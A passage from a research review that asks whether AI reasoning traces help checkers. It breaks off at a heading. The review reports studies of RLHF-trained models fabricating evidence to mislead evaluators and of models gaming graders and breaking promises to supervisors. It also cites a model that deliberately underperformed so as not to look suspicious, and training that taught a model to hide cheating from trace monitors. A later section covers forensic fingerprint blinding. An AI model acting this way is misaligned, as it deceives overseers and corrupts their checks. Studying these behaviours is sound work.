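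Participants' comments suggest how this happened. One wrote that no information "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be right. That inference can be reasonable. If research exposes 40% of wrong answers and never contradicts a correct one, someone who starts out 75% confident and finds nothing wrong should become about 83% confident. But their confidence would drop sharply whenever they found an error, so average confidence in wrong answers would fall. It rose, so participants can't have been finding many errors.

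The research questions were little help because they came from the model that had made the mistake. Experts judged only 39% of them likely to lead a non-expert towards the correct answer when GPT-4 was wrong.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise in confidence to confirmation bias. But a layperson's reading can support a wrong answer to a legal question, so people might have reached the same answer without seeing GPT-4's. The study can't rule this out because everyone saw GPT-4's answer before doing the research. Everyone also read GPT-4's full written answer, so the study does not measure how much the supporting text influenced them beyond the choice itself.

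An earlier experiment by the same team did vary what people read. The 192 participants discussed difficult questions with a chatbot, and half of them first read arguments for both possible answers. The chatbot alone was right 75% of the time. People were right 73% of the time if they had read both sets of arguments and 69% if they had not. According to the paper's extended version (2025), the arguments improved accuracy when the chatbot was wrong. This fits Palod and colleagues' result with such arguments, but the people who read them still did no better overall than if they had deferred to the chatbot.

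### Recommendations with and without a rationale

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) reports a field experiment in which 228 evaluators screened 48 proposals, making 3,002 decisions in all. Some worked alone, some saw a language model's recommendation to pass or reject each proposal, and others saw the same recommendation with a written rationale. The proposals were real submissions to a competition run through MIT Solve, and an independent expert panel set the standard for a correct decision (Wright, 2026, *AI explanations may do more harm than good*).

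The 2025 paper found that people made better decisions with AI recommendations than alone, whether or not the recommendations came with rationales. The rationales made evaluators follow the AI more often but didn't improve their decisions further. According to *Innovating with Generative AI* (2026), a later version of the paper found that recommendations improved decisions only when they came without rationales. Both versions imply that the rationales added nothing useful, but only the later one supports the claim that they removed the benefit of the recommendations.

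The harm came mainly from recommendations to reject. Wright reports that evaluators followed these more readily when they came with a rationale, and so turned down more proposals that the experts would have advanced. The rationales also reduced "productive overrides", the researchers' term for cases where a person correctly goes against a mistaken recommendation. According to Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a company blog post, agreement with the AI was roughly 75% in both groups that received its help, compared with 54% among people working alone. If those figures are right, the rationales affected which recommendations people followed more than how many.

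The experts' opinion is an imperfect standard because a proposal they liked might still have failed. The rationales were also polished arguments for one verdict, so the result may not apply to raw reasoning traces.

Professional knowledge doesn't reliably protect people from this kind of influence. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin gave 50 specialists in causal inference an AI agent to help with a data analysis. At four points, two options were reasonable, and a coin flip decided which one the agent would argue for. The specialists chose the agent's option 86% of the time. When they later justified their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, and only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Both options were defensible, so the specialists weren't accepting errors. But since the agent's position was random, they can't have agreed with it so often because it had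 found the better option.

### The case for showing reasoning to overseers

Some errors are visible only in the reasoning. This is clearest in a mathematical proof, where there is nothing to check without the argument. For *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions to recent Olympiad-level problems. Mathematicians spent more than 500 hours marking 1,860 steps in 200 solutions and found that 42% of the steps were wrong or depended on an earlier mistake.

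GPT-5 was good at finding these steps, but Llama 3.3 70B missed most of them in the same proofs. GPT-5's balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on correct steps and its accuracy on wrong ones, was 86.5%. Llama's was 54.3%, close to the 50% it would have scored by approving every step. Together with the published harmonic mean of the same two accuracies, that score shows that Llama approved about 98% of the correct steps but caught only about 10% of the wrong ones, so the proofs gave it almost no useful evidence.

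A trace can also contain a better answer than the reply. In *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026), researchers pressured Qwen3-32B to abandon its answers. On three question sets, the trace still reached the correct answer in 50–55% of cases when the model first gave in. In those cases, an overseer who saw only the reply would have taken it for an ordinary mistake, without knowing that the model had worked out the correct answer and then given the user a different one.

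The argument for seeing the reasoning is strongest when the overseer is checking for misconduct. Suppose an agent has to make a program pass its tests and does so by altering the tests. The agent may report only that all the tests pass, but describe the plan in its trace. The overseer reads the trace to look for an admission, not to decide whether the answer is convincing. An admission is informative even if the rest of the trace is a poor account of how the model reached its answer. In Young's experiment, for instance, acknowledgments of planted hints appeared far more often in traces than in replies.

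This case is sound, but it mainly supports reading traces for evidence of cheating. A model's admission in its trace is good evidence that it cheated, but the lack of one is much weaker evidence of honesty. Tu and colleagues' judges instead took the lack of doubt in Qwen3-8B's account of remembering a name as a reason to believe the name was correct.

### What a checker needs in order to benefit

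A checker who already knows the answer can use a trace without depending on it. Recchia and colleagues found signs of this when they reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment in which people working with a chatbot had outperformed both the chatbot and people working alone. On factual questions, participants did best when they didn't consult the chatbot, and those who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with it on average (4.5, compared with 5.6). Harder questions probably led to longer conversations, so the messages may not have done any harm. The participants may have succeeded by answering what they knew and deferring to the chatbot on the rest, a strategy that adds nothing once the model knows everything the person does.

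Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models check one another's worked solutions in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning. When a stronger model wrote the solutions, the checkers caught a much smaller share of its errors and accepted only a slightly larger share of its correct solutions. Checkers that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking them, most clearly on problems of medium difficulty. On the hardest problems, extra ability helped only above a certain level.

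Filtering therefore works better on a weak model's answers. When GPT-4o screened the solutions of two Gemma models and kept only those it judged correct, the accuracy gap between the smaller and larger model shrank by about three-quarters. Zhou and colleagues always showed the checkers the full solution, so they can't tell how much the reasoning contributed. But their result suggests that overseers will find it hardest to check models more capable than themselves, which are the ones that most need checking.

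Judges also do better when they can think before they decide. Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, asked small Qwen3 models to pick the better of two replies. The models were about ten percentage points more accurate when they reasoned first. When the researchers padded the worse reply to make it longer, the 4-billion-parameter model's verdicts were consistent 83% of the time with reasoning and 74% without. Tu and colleagues did not let their judges reason, which they acknowledge as a limitation, so their figures may exaggerate how easily a trace would mislead a judge in normal use.

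More thinking helps only if the judge uses it to check the steps. *C2-Faith* (2026) examined what o4-mini wrote when it judged reasoning in which the researchers had corrupted a step. o4-mini used phrases such as "does not follow" when it caught the bad step, and wrote that the step "directly follows" or was valid when it missed it. It caught corrupted steps more often if they contained concrete mathematics, such as fractions or equations, than if they only described a procedure.

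Many wrong traces contain no such step. In *Detection Is Not Enough* (2026), a program checked the arithmetic in models' traces without access to the correct answers. In 67.1% of the traces that ended in a wrong answer, every equation it could check was true. The program flagged traces with the wrong plan less often than it flagged correct solutions. The arithmetic in those traces was fine but solved a different problem, which a checker can notice only by working out what the original problem requires.

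## Does training reward reasoning that convinces?

Training rewards convincing text whenever the reward depends on someone's approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people rate or compare a model's replies. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict their judgements, and the developer trains the first model to score well with it. These raters miss errors. According to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), they also often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and reward models learn that preference.

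### What approval pays for

The quantities from the first worked example show how weak the reward for accuracy can be. If A is accuracy and c and w are the acceptance rates for correct and wrong answers, then:

approval = Ac + (1 − A)w

Suppose a model is right 60% of the time (A = 0.60), and a reader accepts 70% of its correct answers (c = 0.70) and 50% of its wrong ones (w = 0.50). One extra percentage point of accuracy then raises approval by c − w, or 0.2 points, because the reader would have accepted half of those answers anyway. Raising both c and w by one point raises approval by a full point. Making every answer five points more convincing therefore raises approval as much as making the model 25 points more accurate. If a reader can't tell right from wrong at all, c equals w and greater accuracy doesn't raise approval.

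Developers usually train reasoning models on final answers that a program can check, such as the result of a mathematics problem. The reward is then A. Since c and w do not affect it, this training does not directly reward the trace for being convincing.

### More approval for the same accuracy

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, were the first to show clearly that ordinary RLHF can make a model's errors more convincing to people. They trained one small model to answer two-option questions about long passages, with an argument for each answer, and another to write programs. They then asked 35 experienced readers and 10 programming students to judge the models' work from before and after training, without telling them which was which. Readers had three minutes per question, and programmers had ten minutes and could run their own tests.

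| Task and training reward | Change in approval | Mistaken judgements | Wrong answers accepted (w) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, reward model built for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Accuracy barely improved. If it did not change, these figures imply that evaluators accepted 8 to 14 more wrong answers out of every hundred. The number of correct answers they accepted fell by about five in the first row, rose by one in the second and stayed level in the third, so nearly all the additional answers they accepted were wrong.

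Wen and colleagues calculated w only from questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each reading question had two options, so the model must have given the same wrong answer both times, and only the argument had changed. For the reading questions, this rules out the possibility that training had removed the obvious errors and left the plausible ones, but that remains possible for the programs, since two wrong programs can differ in many ways.

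After training, the model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. It made up economic statistics to defend a wrong answer about open-access publishing, and an evaluator cited them as a reason for agreeing. Its programs became harder to read and better at passing the tests that evaluators wrote. One of them passed every test the evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. Evaluators put at least as much effort into checking the trained model's programs as they did for the original model's, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests.

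In another experiment, Wen and colleagues rewarded the models only for being correct. Accuracy improved, and w rose much less than under the other rewards. On the reading questions, the arguments remained unconvincing, and evaluators often answered that they were unsure. These results support the idea that rewarding approval and rewarding correct answers have different effects.

The programming result complicates that contrast, because no person or reward model scored the programs during training. The model was rewarded if its program passed the two simplest of the problem's tests, which numbered 34 on average. The researchers chose this rule to imitate their evaluators, who wrote about 2.4 simple tests per program. An automatic check that covers too little can therefore reward programs that only look correct, much as a hurried person does.

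Neither model was a reasoning model. The reading model stated its answer before arguing for it, so its arguments were post-hoc. Evaluators had three minutes, too little time to properly read passages that averaged about 5,000 tokens, and they might have caught more errors with more time.

### Persuasion and accuracy in political conversations

A much larger study found a similar trade-off in what models say during an argument. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models talk with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues and try to move them towards assigned positions. They then compared participants' opinions, on a 100-point scale, with those of people who had not had a persuasive conversation. They also extracted 466,769 factual claims from about 91,000 conversations. A model with web search rated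 the claims, and its ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers.

The most effective of eight instructions was to concentrate on facts and evidence. It moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. But it made the most persuasive models less accurate. Under this instruction, 62% of the claims by a March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate according to fact-checking, compared with 78% under the others.

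Changes in training had mixed effects.

| Change | Persuasion (points) | Claims rated accurate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer version of GPT-4o instead of an older one | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward model picks the most persuasive of several replies (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Further training on successful conversations (Llama models) | +0.3, not significant | +4.9 |
| Instruction to invent information (Llama 405B) | −0.7, not significant | −2.5 |

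The last two rows show that persuasion and accuracy do not have to move in opposite directions. They also suggest that inaccuracy itself did not persuade people. Across all conditions, Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims predicted persuasion, and that inaccurate claims had no additional effect after controlling for the total number. Models became more persuasive by making more claims, and a larger share of those claims were wrong. In the conditions the researchers identified as most persuasive, models made 22.1 claims per conversation and 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% on average. That is between six and seven false claims per conversation instead of about one.

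Hackenburg and colleagues varied prompts, models and training, but not the length of a model's reasoning, and participants did not see reasoning traces. Adding claims to a conversation may have the same effect as adding steps to a trace, but the study doesn't test this. Extra thinking can even weaken a model's argument, as it did for two of the three models that Zhao, Li and colleagues tested with the trace hidden. Hackenburg and colleagues' study also can't provide c or w, because political opinions have no agreed correct answer.

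### Why a test can teach guessing

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) describes a different weakness of rewarding correct final answers. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so guessing earns more on average than abstaining if the model has any chance of being right. Of the ten widely used tests that Kalai and colleagues examined, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

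Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions on a 100-question test. The first declines to answer the other 40. The second guesses and gets four of them right, so it scores 64 and ranks higher, despite giving 36 wrong answers. A developer who trains models to do well on such tests will favour the second.

Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model how confident it must be before it answers. With a threshold t, a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. A model whose chance of being right is p can then expect to score:

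p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t, so the model gains by answering only when it is confident enough. At a threshold of 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point, as in the net score that Artificial Analysis publishes. At 0.75, it loses three points. The paper gives two, which is the penalty for a threshold of two-thirds. With the three-point penalty, the guessing model in the example would score 64 − 108 = −44, while the cautious one would still score 60.

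A guess can also look like knowledge. Kalai and colleagues point out that bluffs tend to be specific, such as "September 30" instead of "sometime in autumn". They asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and it gave three different wrong dates.

Kalai and colleagues' argument could help explain why several models abstained less when they reasoned for longer. If training rewards correct answers and never penalises wrong ones, it encourages a model to keep looking for an answer instead of abstaining. But the argument applies equally to short and long reasoning, and it doesn't explain why Grok-3 mini abstained more as its reasoning grew. The researchers also didn't train models under different scoring rules to measure the effect.

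### Models that side with their grader

A model may also learn during training to do whatever it believes will earn reward from its grader, the automated process that scores its outputs. This is hard to detect while the grader rewards what the developer wants, because a model that follows either one behaves the same way. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated the two by changing what the model believed. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of generated fictitious documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other learned the reverse.

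The researchers applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then complete a coding task that required breaking the promise.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty |
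|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version already broke its promise about 87% of the time before reading any documents. Learning that the grader rewarded completion therefore changed little, while learning that it rewarded honesty made the model keep its promise. A second test, on falsifying reports, showed a similar pattern. The late version also followed the grader more on trivial coding style choices, though the increase was clear on only two of the four main coding tests.

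Højmark and colleagues found that the late version's longer reasoning, which might have given it more chances to recall the documents, did not adequately explain the change. Training a model to cheat on tests also made it more sensitive to the grader. For one coding habit, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 for Kimi K2.5.

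These graders mostly ran tests on code, and the models didn't have to persuade a reader. The results still show that a checkable reward can produce a model that responds to its checker rather than to the purpose of the task. If the checker is a person or a judge model reading an explanation, such a model has an incentive to write whatever that reader will accept. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documentation in which a Claude Mythos model obtained the correct answers without permission, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks".

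Today's released models go through safety training, and some rarely cheat. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that in December 2026 tests by the company Gray Swan, GPT-6.2 Astra gamed the scoring in 0.8% of scenarios and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. The tests measured cheating rather than persuasion, but the range suggests that a developer's choices matter a great deal.

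### Penalising what a trace admits

Google has described a case in which training did put pressure on the trace. A penalty for shortcuts was meant for a model's actions but was accidentally applied to its written reasoning too. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives this as an example of why Google does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The figures come from a passage in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*.

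During training, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of cheating in its solutions became 26% more common. The share of cheating cases that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of cases also grew by 26%, then for every 100 cases at the start there were 126 at the end. Unmentioned cases would have risen from about 11 to 46, and openly discussed ones would have fallen from about 89 to 80, a much smaller drop than the 61% fall in cheating-related words.

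In a comparable run, after Google hid the model's thoughts, the frequency of such words stayed about the same throughout, so the penalty was probably the cause. But this was one small run of a model that Google did not release.

The penalty taught the model to leave things out, which is not quite the same as teaching it to argue well. This may be worse for an overseer who reads traces to look for cheating, because a developer who rewards traces for looking honest can train the model to stop admitting that it cheats while it continues to do so.

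### Rewarding reasoning that a weaker checker can verify

Some training deliberately rewards the trace, such as when a judge model scores each step. If the score depends only on the judge's approval, training creates the same incentive that Wen and colleagues studied, but with a judge model instead of a person. Weak judges accepted most wrong answers from Qwen3-8B once they saw its traces, so a model may often be able to win approval without being right.

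An alternative is to combine the judge's verdict with the correct answer. The developer gives the model's reasoning to a deliberately weaker checker, rewards the model when the checker accepts a correct answer, and penalises it when the checker accepts a wrong one:

reward = Ac − (1 − A)w

At the earlier values (A = 0.60, c = 0.70, w = 0.50), one more percentage point of accuracy adds c + w, or 1.2 points, to the reward, while raising c and w together by one point adds only 0.2. Under plain approval, these gains were 0.2 and 1. The new rule also rewards the model for making its errors easier to spot, and using a weak checker favours steps simple enough for it to follow.

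Without the penalty for accepted wrong answers, a model that could not tell which of its answers were wrong would gain by arguing confidently for all of them. Even with the penalty, the incentive to persuade returns as the model becomes more accurate. At 90% accuracy, raising both c and w by one point adds 0.8 points, because most of the answers that become more convincing are correct.

The rule also requires the developer to know the right answers, which is possible for mathematics problems with known solutions but not for the questions on which people most need a model's help. A model trained this way might also produce checkable reasoning on those questions, or it might just learn to satisfy one particular checker. To find out, researchers would have to test it with readers who took no part in the training and measure both c and w.

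## How do forensic laboratories blind their examiners, and does it work?

Blinding withholds information that could sway a checker's judgement without being evidence for it, whereas training changes the text the checker reads. A fingerprint examiner doesn't need to know that a suspect has confessed, so a laboratory can withhold the confession permanently. But Dror points out that relevant information can also cause bias. An examiner has to see the suspect's fingerprint to compare it with the one from the crime scene, so the laboratory can only delay showing it.

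### Recording the crime-scene print first

*A Review of the FBI's Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (DOJ Office of the Inspector General, 2011) describes how the FBI Laboratory changed its procedure after the Mayfield case. An examiner now starts with the latent print alone, tracing it ridge by ridge, marking its features and any signs of distortion on a photograph, and deciding whether it is good enough to identify someone. The examiner looks at a known print only after making that decision, and marks anything new they rely on on a second photograph so that the first record stays intact.

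An earlier proposal from 2008, called sequential unmasking, also put the crime-scene evidence first. It let examiners change their first analysis as much as they liked afterwards, provided they documented the changes. Dror, Thompson and Meissner (2015), in *Context Management Toolbox*, objected that documenting a change makes possible bias visible but doesn't prevent it. Their alternative, linear sequential unmasking, also limits the changes. They suggest several possible limits:

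- The laboratory caps the share of the analysis that an examiner may change.
- Examiners may add features to the first record but not remove any.
- Examiners rate their confidence in each feature before seeing the suspect's sample, for instance by marking it green, yellow or red. They may revise the doubtful ones fairly freely. A change to a confident one goes to another examiner for blind review, or the laboratory forbids it.

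Confidence ratings can also help identify difficult prints early. If an examiner marks many features as doubtful, several people can analyse the print separately and agree on what it shows before any of them sees a suspect's print.

### Deciding what an examiner should see, and when

Linear sequential unmasking suits work in which someone compares two samples. In 2021 Dror and the psychologist Jeff Kukucka expanded it to cover any forensic task, including those with nothing to compare. The expanded procedure ranks each piece of information by its biasing power (how strongly it pushes an examiner towards a conclusion), its objectivity (how little its meaning depends on who reads it) and its relevance (how essential it is to the task). Examiners start with whatever is least biasing, most objective and most relevant. In an example from *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, a pathologist should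 examine the body before considering anything else.

Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022) turned these criteria into a worksheet in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions*. The worksheet is mainly for case managers, who read incoming material and decide what to pass on to the examiner. The case manager enters each item and its source, rates the item from 1 to 5 on each criterion, and records how the laboratory will limit its influence. Low ratings are better, so the case manager rates subjectivity and irrelevance instead of objectivity and relevance.

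The table below applies the paper's general ratings to the Mayfield case. The last column shows how the laboratory would handle each item under the expanded procedure.

| Information | Biasing power | Subjectivity | Irrelevance | Who sees it, and when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latent print from the bag | 1 | 3, or up to 5 if unclear | 1 | The examiner sees it first and records its features |
| Ranked list from the database search | 4 | 4 | 3 | A second analyst runs the search and shuffles the candidates. The examiner sees the ranks and scores only after a first decision |
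| Mayfield's print | 4 | 4 | 1 | The examiner sees it once the record of the latent print is complete |
| The first examiner's conclusion | 4 | 3 | 5 | The verifier does not see it |
| Mayfield's religion and legal clients | 4 | 4 | 5 | The case manager withholds it from every examiner |

On this scale, Mayfield's print is as biasing as his religion, but it is essential to the task, so the examiner still sees it, but late. The researchers rated the items using their own judgement, informed by earlier experiments. They did not test whether two case managers would rate the same item alike, and they do not say how high a rating should be before a laboratory withholds an item altogether.

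### Which of the Mayfield errors these steps would have stopped

After seeing Mayfield's print, Terry Green changed five of the seven features he had marked for the database search. A cap on changes would probably have prevented this. The confidence rule might have too, but nobody knows how confident he had been in his first markings.

Green also charted five points that did not exist on the true source's finger, and a rule that allowed additions but no deletions would have allowed all five. *Office of the Inspector General's Assessment of the FBI Laboratory's Responses*, a chapter of the office's 2006 review, recommends that examiners give less weight to any feature they find in the latent print only after seeing the known one. Green could still have charted the five points under that rule, but they would have counted for less.

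Shuffling the candidates would probably have made little difference, since Green chose the one the computer had ranked fourth. Withholding Mayfield's background would not have prevented the first identification either. The examiners did not know his religion when they made it, although CSAFE's *A Practical Tool for Information Management in Forensic Decisions* (2025), a summary of the worksheet from a publicly funded American research centre, suggests that his religion might have biased them. A case manager might have helped in April, when the examiners knew his religion and refused to reconsider the identification.

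A blind verifier would not have known that Green had already declared a match. That would have removed the influence that Michael Wieners later admitted. It's less clear whether John Massey, who verified the match first, was influenced in the same way.

None of these steps removes the ten points of real resemblance between Mayfield's finger and the true source's, so an examiner who followed them all in the right order would still have found those points and might still have declared a match. The outcome would then have depended on how the examiner explained the upper left part of the print, which did not fit Mayfield and which the examiners in the case attributed to a second touch. FBI examiners must now support such an explanation with physical signs that they observed while analysing the latent print, and be as confident in it as in the identification. This requirement addresses the error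 more directly than any of the blinding measures, though it does not hide information.

### Verification by someone who does not know the result

At the time of the Mayfield case, an FBI examiner could choose the colleague who would verify an identification, and that colleague knew the first examiner's name and conclusion. Review teams that the FBI set up afterwards proposed one blind verification per report. The verifier would receive the real pair of prints with a decoy latent print and a decoy known print, and up to 10% of these packages would contain no match.

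The Office of the Inspector General objected that, under this plan, the blind verification would always come first in a case, so the verifier would know when to be careful and when to relax. It recommended instead placing non-matching pairs, chosen by someone other than the first examiner, in a small percentage of all verifications.

By 2011 the FBI had tried making decoys and found it difficult and slow. It settled on blind verification of "single conclusions", cases in which the examiner reaches a conclusion about only one latent print. A supervisor picks a verifier from a different team, who receives an unmarked photograph of the latent print but no screen images from the database search, which would reveal that a computer had suggested the match. Exclusions and inconclusive results go through the same process, so a blind verifier can't assume that the first examiner found a match. The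 examiners the Office interviewed said they could not guess the earlier result.

| Recommended in 2006 | What the FBI had done by 2011 |
|---|---|
| Record the analysis of the latent print before a full comparison | Adopted, including for prints that examiners search in the database |
| Give less weight to features found only after seeing the known print | Not in the written procedures, though trainers urge caution |
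| Put decoy non-matches into a small share of all verifications | Replaced by blind verification of single conclusions |
| Consider a second verification when a database search leads to an identification from one print | Extended to all single identifications, which get one ordinary and one blind verification |
| Consider a fresh examination by new people when a verifier disagrees | Not adopted. The two examiners discuss the case first, but a blind verifier checks any identification that results |
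| Have new examiners repeat the work when another laboratory disagrees | Managers review the dispute, and a blind verifier checks the conclusion |

The Office considered 17 of its 18 recommendations settled, including several that the FBI had met in a different way or only in part. The remaining one concerned a review of death-penalty cases, which was still under way.

Most verifications remained unblinded. In an ordinary verification, the second examiner receives the first examiner's notes and knows both the conclusion and which finger to look at. The FBI still called this an "independent" examination. *The Inspector General's Follow-up Report on the FBI Latent Fingerprint Unit* (2011), a post on a forensic science and law blog, rejects that description on the grounds that someone who solves a mathematics problem after seeing the answer has not solved it independently, even if they did all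 the working. The objection is sound. A verifier who knows the first conclusion can still catch a mistake, but their agreement is weaker evidence than a court would assume from the word "independent".

### Line-ups of several samples

In an evidence line-up, the examiner compares the crime-scene sample with one sample from the suspect and several foils, which are samples from people the laboratory knows to be innocent. If the suspect is also innocent and the examiner wrongly declares a match, the match may be to a foil, and the laboratory will notice the error. With five foils that resemble the crime-scene sample as closely as the suspect's does, the laboratory would catch five out of six such errors.

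That condition is hard to meet after a database search, because the computer has picked the suspect from millions of people for having prints similar to the latent print. Ordinary foils would look much less like it. One of the Inspector General's consultants raised a similar concern about decoys, warning that few non-matching prints are hard to tell apart. The search that produced Mayfield's name returned a kind of line-up of 20 candidates, but none was a known innocent whose selection would have exposed the mistake.

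Quigley-McBride and colleagues list experiments that tested line-ups on students, trainees and expert fingerprint examiners. They rate a line-up's biasing power at 2, compared with 4 for the usual comparison with one suspect, and attribute the improvement to examiners becoming more conservative. A higher threshold for declaring a match reduces false matches but can lead examiners to miss true ones.

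### What researchers have measured

The best data on independent verification come from the large test by Ulery and colleagues, in which examiners made six false matches. Different examiners judged the same pairs without knowing one another's answers, much as a blind verifier would. The Office of the Inspector General reports that such a second opinion would have caught all six false matches and most of the true matches that examiners wrongly excluded. If two examiners' errors were unrelated, then at the test's rate of false matches, both would falsely match the same pair about once in 460,000 comparisons.

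Examiners' errors are probably related, though, since a pair of prints as similar as the one in the Mayfield case could mislead many people. The test also included no verifiers who knew the first result, so it shows the value of a second opinion but not how much of that value comes from blinding. Evidence on that point is indirect. Knowing an earlier decision sways examiners, so hiding it should remove that influence. Neither the test nor this indirect evidence shows how many errors blind verification prevents in casework.

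Research on database rankings is similar. In *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, participants compared a criminal's face with the faces of three candidates. They thought a candidate looked more like the criminal if they believed the software had given that candidate a high score, although the researchers had assigned the scores at random. This is a good reason to hide scores from examiners, but the experiment did not compare error rates with the scores shown and hidden.

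One direct test of changing the order of information found no benefit. Oberlader and Verschuere (2025), in *Challenges and future directions in studying sequencing as a debiasing strategy*, discuss their preregistered experiment in which 308 laypeople used a standard scoring tool to estimate the risk that a fictitious offender would commit another crime. One group saw only the information the tool required. A second group also read irrelevant details before using it, and a third read them afterwards. The irrelevant details biased the estimates equally in both groups that read them.

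Kukucka and Quigley-McBride replied that this was not a fair test of the expanded procedure, which would exclude irrelevant details instead of postponing them. They also objected that after participants used the tool, the researchers told them the correct score, which doesn't happen in real cases. Oberlader and Verschuere answered that experts in their field often use irrelevant material because they have little guidance on what is relevant. They also said that the feedback gave everyone the same starting point.

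Both sides have a point, but the feedback makes the result more worrying for laboratories. Participants in the third group were given a correct, untainted score and still moved away from it after reading the irrelevant details. Recording a judgment before seeing such details may therefore do little if the examiner can freely change it later, which supports the limits on changes that Dror and colleagues proposed. However, the experiment did not test those limits, and laypeople assessing risk are doing a very different task from experts comparing fingerprints.

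Evidence from working laboratories is thinner. The FBI used blind verification to re-examine 174 old identifications, each from a single latent print and a database search, and confirmed every one. With no disagreements in 174 cases, the true rate could be as high as about 1.7%. The exercise suggests that false identifications of this kind were uncommon before the reforms, but it had no comparison group, so it can't show that blinding reduces them. By 2011 the FBI also knew of no false identification or exclusion in its fingerprint reports since the Mayfield case. That is weak evidence too, because the laboratory learned of the Mayfield error only when another country's police found the true source.

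Laboratories have adopted linear sequential unmasking, its expanded form and case managers largely on principle. The principle is reasonable, since experiments have repeatedly found that the information these procedures control sways examiners. But Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite no comparison of error rates with and without the procedures, and they found few published accounts of how laboratories put them into practice. They do cite an experiment in which mock jurors gave more weight to an expert who had followed procedures to reduce bias. Unless the procedures reduce errors, that extra weight was unwarranted, because the testimony became more convincing without becoming more accurate.

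### Objections from the laboratory

Many examiners doubt that they need blinding. In 2017, Kukucka and colleagues published a survey of 403 experienced examiners from 21 countries. Most believed that they were immune to bias or could reduce it through willpower, and fewer than half supported blind testing. Many saw bias as a problem for other examiners but not for themselves. The survey can't show which of them were wrong, but the experiments on case information give little reason to trust willpower, since examiners changed their decisions even when told to ignore that information.

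A more practical objection is that examiners need some context, and that some evidence can't be separated from it. A bloodstain analyst has to know about the crime scene, and a bite mark itself shows that the crime was violent. Green argued similarly after the Mayfield error, writing that he had lacked background information about the image, but the Office of the Inspector General found that this had not caused the error. In fingerprint work, a case manager can usually separate details about the surface that held the print from details about the suspect. This is harder in forensic psychology, because experts often disagree about what is relevant.

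Strict ordering could also make examiners miss real features. A known print can draw an examiner's attention to a faint but real feature of the latent print, and the blog post on the FBI's reforms argues that using such a clue is not necessarily circular. It notes that FBI examiners may still go back and forth between the prints as often as they like, so the process is less linear than its name suggests. Dror himself warned in 2009 that a ban on all re-analysis might throw away useful information along with the bias. The 2015 proposal is a compromise, but it includes no measurements of how many real features examiners would miss under each kind of limit.

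Blinding also takes time and staff. The Inspector General warned in 2006 that the FBI could not introduce the new documentation without many more examiners or fewer cases. Shuffling a list of candidates requires a second analyst, and a case manager has to read every file. The FBI responded by using blind verification mainly for single conclusions, where examiners have no other print from the case that could reveal a mistake. That policy would have covered the Mayfield identification, but in a case with several identifications, the verifier still knows what the first examiner found.

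## Can checkers of model answers be blinded in the same way?

A reasoning trace is harder to deal with than a suspect's confession. The trace for a physics problem may contain a derivation that a checker can test, so it can be both biasing and essential, like the suspect's fingerprint. When a model without a search engine recalls an obscure date, its trace can't contain information that its weights lack. The trace may show how unsure the model was, but it may also make a guess look like a memory. Whether to hide a trace, delay it or show it at once therefore depends on the question and on what the checker knows.

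### Judging the answer without the trace

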